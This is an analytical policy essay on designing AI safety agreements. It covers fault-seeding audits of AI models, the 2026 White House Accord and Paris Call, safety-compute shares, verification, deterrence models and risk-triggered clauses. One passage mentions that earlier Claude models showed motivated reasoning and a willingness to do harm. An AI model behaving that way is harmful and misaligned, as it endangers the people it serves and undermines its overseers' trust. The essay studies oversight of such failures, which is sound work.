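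A lab can estimate how many real faults remain in a system by planting some of its own. Suppose it hides 50 faults, and auditors who don't know where they are find 40 of them, along with 120 real ones. If real faults are equally hard to find, the auditors have found 80 percent of those too, and about 30 remain. If the 18,000 security issues Anthropic fixed were also 80 percent of the total, another 4,500 would remain undiscovered; if they were 50 percent, another 18,000 would.

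How quickly auditors find the faults would also help identify the form of the returns. If they find 20 of the 50 in the first month, 12 in the second and 7 in the third, they are finding about 40 percent of the remaining faults each month, which matches the exponential form. If they find the same number of additional faults each time they double their total time, the returns are logarithmic. If the curve stayed the same over several generations of models, a lab could predict what the next round of auditing would cost and achieve. The lab would still have to judge how much of the risk comes from the faults auditors miss.

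Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so labs should also use real faults they already know about. Anthropic could give the Claude models from before the July incidents to auditors who haven't heard about the incidents, and see how long they take to find the motivated reasoning and the willingness to do harm.

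## Using the estimates to design an agreement

Until labs make those measurements, negotiators aiming for a stated level of risk will have to guess how much safety work it takes. Suppose they want to cut the full-speed risk in Gan's model from 75 to 50 percent, with customers giving up the compute. In his model, the safety share would have to be about 21 percent if safety research is as productive as he assumes, and about 48 percent if it is half as productive. Both figures start from a full-speed risk of 75 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, no share would be large enough to reach the target.

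Besides the size of the share, the parties would have to settle who joins, what total the share is calculated from, when companies must spend it, what counts as safety work, how inspectors check it, and when the terms change.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised to have an outside auditor assess whether their safety controls are "operating as intended," according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A company with weak controls could pass such an audit if its controls worked as designed. There is also no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so different companies' audits may not be comparable. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

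The leaders of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way to shut down their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But the Call has no penalties or binding deadlines, and no international authority can order a shutdown, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*.

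Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and neither the US nor the Chinese government signed the Call (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

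Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote their plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, IFP wants incentives for companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest work to safety or wider use of existing AI. IFP hasn't set the threshold or the amount to move, and it expects that even paced research might improve AI much faster than research does today.

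| | Spending | Speed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Not fixed | Not limited | Audits of each company's controls, with no common limit |
| Paris Call | Not fixed | Not limited | Shared evaluation methods, with no common limit |
| IFP's plan | Moves resources after a threshold, amount not set | Slows only the most dangerous research | A threshold for research activities, not a probability |

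None of the three could be converted into a probability of catastrophe, even with a perfect model.

### Who joins and what they promise

A safety share that works for American labs may achieve little if a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a rival that is six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. The middle column below assumes that whichever country finishes the takeoff period first can end the danger for both. The last column assumes that the slower country's takeoff continues and remains dangerous.

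| What the leading country does | Global risk if finishing first ends the danger | Global risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 25% safety share, paid for by customers | 57% | 99% |
| 25% safety share, 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
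| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's systems when there is no rival, but here it raises the total risk because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period. That gives the rival time to reach the most dangerous levels of capability too.

The case for including the rival is strong in both columns, but how strong depends on whether finishing first would end the danger, which nobody knows. If it wouldn't, the rival's safety work could matter as much as the leader's. With compute floors that delay the leader by a year, the global risk is 90 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the rival learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 35 percent if the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

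The table is also relevant to IFP's plan, which allows companies to move resources into either safety or wider use. In Gan's model, a year's pause leaves a 29 percent risk if the freed compute goes to safety research and a 71 percent risk if everything goes to customers. The two risks would be equal if safety research achieved nothing. The model leaves out one of IFP's reasons for wider use, that new applications and scientific advances are valuable in themselves.

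Negotiators also need to choose the accounting period for the share, because compute grows so quickly. Suppose a lab must devote 20 percent of each year's chip-hours to safety, and its compute doubles every six months. Only a third of the year's chip-hours fall in the first half, so the lab could devote 5 percent to safety in that half and 27.5 percent in the second, and still average 20 percent. But it would learn only 1.34 times as fast as usual over the year, instead of 1.5 times with a steady share. About a third of the extra learning would be lost, and the rest would come later.

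A monthly minimum would prevent this. The argument for it is only moderately strong, because it relies on Gan's assumption that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If the amount matters too, spending more in the second half is less harmful.

### What inspectors can check

Total compute is the easiest term to verify, since inspectors can count chips and data centers. Splitting it into training and inference requires workload logs or company accounts. Anthropic's registration statement already gives an upper bound on how much of its compute spending goes to serving paying customers.

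But training and inference don't correspond neatly to research and customer service. AI agents that do research run on inference, so a lab could move compute from a training run to thousands of research agents and report that inference had grown. A rule that treats all inference as safe would miss the automated research IFP is worried about.

The share of research spending that goes to safety is the hardest term to verify. Even if auditors could measure it to within six percentage points, about the error Dean and Larsen expect for capability research, a company that reported 25 percent might be spending only 19. In Gan's single-lab model, that would leave a risk of about 52 percent instead of 46. With the same error, a company that reported 10 percent might be spending no more than the usual 5 percent.

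A large commitment is therefore easier to verify than a small one. An agreement could also limit capability research directly and require a minimum level of safety spending, so a company that mislabeled its safety work would still have to slow down.

Verification between rival countries needs technology that isn't ready. IFP recommends a consortium to prototype the technology, hardware for testing it, and a data center built to be fully verifiable. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other country's cooperation.

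### Why growing compute shortens an agreement

An agreement to pause can become harder to enforce even if everyone obeys it. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of pausing, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because its compute would have kept growing while the gap in capability stayed the same.

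An inspection standard that is fast enough at the start of the pause can therefore become too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to discover cheating, they would catch it in time at the start, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they discovered it.

Gan works out how much monitoring is needed by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than cooperating when p is at least 32 percent. Inspectors who would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month have a chance of 1 − e^(−mw) of doing so within w months, so deterrence requires

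m ≥ 0.383 / w.

When the time to catch up, w, is halved, the countries need twice as much monitoring. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can't exceed 0.056, and the agreement fails when w drops below 6.9 months. That happens in month 18.9, but the date moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
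|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart development | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on copying and more on its own research | 2.5 to 8.0 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |

Matched safety research is a spending commitment that prolongs the pause by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. This benefit remains as long as verifying the research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

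The agreement could also limit the number of chips. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on total compute would stop it from shrinking. Chips are also the easiest quantity for inspectors to count. A freeze would be expensive, though, because customers would lose the growth in services that normally continues during a pause.

The dates themselves shouldn't go into a treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs behind them for illustration, with less risk than in his takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, a race would be so dangerous at first that the leader wouldn't restart it even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat of restarting wouldn't deter anyone. Cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation would work for only the first few days.

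Deterrence also provides weak protection, because when the chance of being caught is 32 percent, a country that cheats still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Lowering that success rate to 10 percent would require 0.19 discoveries a month at the start, about three and a half times the rate either country would pay for.

### A clause that raises the safety share

Terms could change with assessed risk instead of on fixed dates. Here is a simple version:

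*Each company devotes at least 10 percent of its compute to safety research every month. If a quarterly review puts the company's hazard above 0.3 percent a month, the minimum rises to 25 percent from that date, and the extra compute comes from customer services. The minimum returns to 10 percent after two consecutive reviews below 0.2 percent.*

Suppose three identical companies sign it and follow Gan's full-speed path, with half of their compute in capability research. With a 10 percent safety share, each company's hazard is 0.21 percent a month at the month 3 review and 0.31 percent at month 6, so the minimum rises in month 6. The total risk over the takeoff period is then 53 percent. The same calculation for other versions gives:

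| Rule | When the share rises to 25% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% share throughout | Never | 65% |
| Trigger of 1% a month, quarterly reviews | Month 15 | 63% |
| Trigger of 1% a month, continuous review | Month 12 | 60% |
| Trigger of 0.3% a month, quarterly reviews | Month 6 | 53% |
| 25% share throughout | At the start | 46% |

A trigger of 1 percent, the same figure the AI Futures Project used for its risk ceiling, is nearly useless here. The hazard is 0.95 percent at the month 12 review, just under the trigger, and 2.6 percent by the next review. The extra safety research then has only three months to help.

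The result also depends on how accurately the assessors estimate the hazard. If they underestimate it by half, the 0.3 percent trigger isn't reached until the month 12 review, and the total risk is about 60 percent. If they overestimate it twofold, the share rises immediately and the risk is 46 percent, but customers give up the compute six months earlier. Under these assumptions, the trigger should be low enough that a false alarm is more likely than a missed alarm.

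Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms also damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A drafter could reduce that pressure by raising the share spent on safety in smaller steps.

This clause doesn't keep the hazard below the level that triggers it. Even with the extra safety research, each company's hazard reaches 19 percent a month at the end of the takeoff period, more than 60 times that level. A second trigger would have to require cuts to capability research, which are the only way in the model to slow the last few months of the takeoff.

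Companies also need an incentive to comply. Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger was met. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so moving another 15 percent of it to safety would take about $1.5 billion of compute away from customers each quarter. If that compute would have earned at least what it cost, a company would rather forfeit a bond smaller than $1.5 billion than comply. If auditors had only a 50 percent chance of noticing a violation, the bond would have to be $3 billion for each quarter.

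### Should an agreement put a number on risk?

Numbers make promises easier to compare. A 25 percent safety share is clearly more than a 10 percent one, while two companies' claims to have robust controls are hard to rank. Numbers also make it easier to catch a company that quietly lowers its commitment, and they let negotiators adjust a promise for a reason everyone can check. If measurements showed that safety research was only half as productive as Gan assumes, negotiators who had agreed on a 50 percent risk would know that a 21 percent safety share was too low.

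A published trigger may also help the parties trust each other. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups could avoid a simulated climate disaster by contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed when nobody knew where the threshold for disaster was, even though the players understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to players doubting that the others would act. With a numerical trigger, each company knows when the others have promised to respond, even though none of them knows where the real danger begins.

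The main argument against numerical targets is that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough, as the fivefold disagreement within the AI Futures Project suggests. Regulators could publish every assessor's estimate instead of averaging them, and act when, say, two out of five exceed the trigger. This would let a worried minority prompt action without letting any one assessor do so alone.

Companies could also game any target, for example by relabeling capability work as safety work or scheduling a dangerous training run between quarterly reviews. Separate limits on capability research would help with the relabeling, and random review dates would help with the scheduling. Neither would stop a company from pressing assessors for a lower estimate, which is a good reason to attach legal duties to quantities that auditors can measure and to use risk estimates mainly to decide when those duties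 change.

Targets might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Smaller labs have complained about the US government's unpublished framework for testing AI models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the framework may determine who gets a head start. The problem would be worse with a limit on total risk. If three companies each had a risk allowance of 1 percent a month and a fourth company entered, regulators would have to cut each allowance to 0.75 percent, let the total rise to 4 percent, or keep the newcomer out. The three existing companies would prefer that regulators keep it out.

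A minimum safety share is fairer to newcomers because the spending it requires grows with a company's compute, but the cost of an audit may not grow in the same way. An audit that cost $20 million a year would be 0.05 percent of a $40 billion compute budget and 10 percent of a $200 million one. Regulators could exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier, or pay for their audits, as long as a larger lab couldn't use the exemption by moving its research into a small subsidiary.
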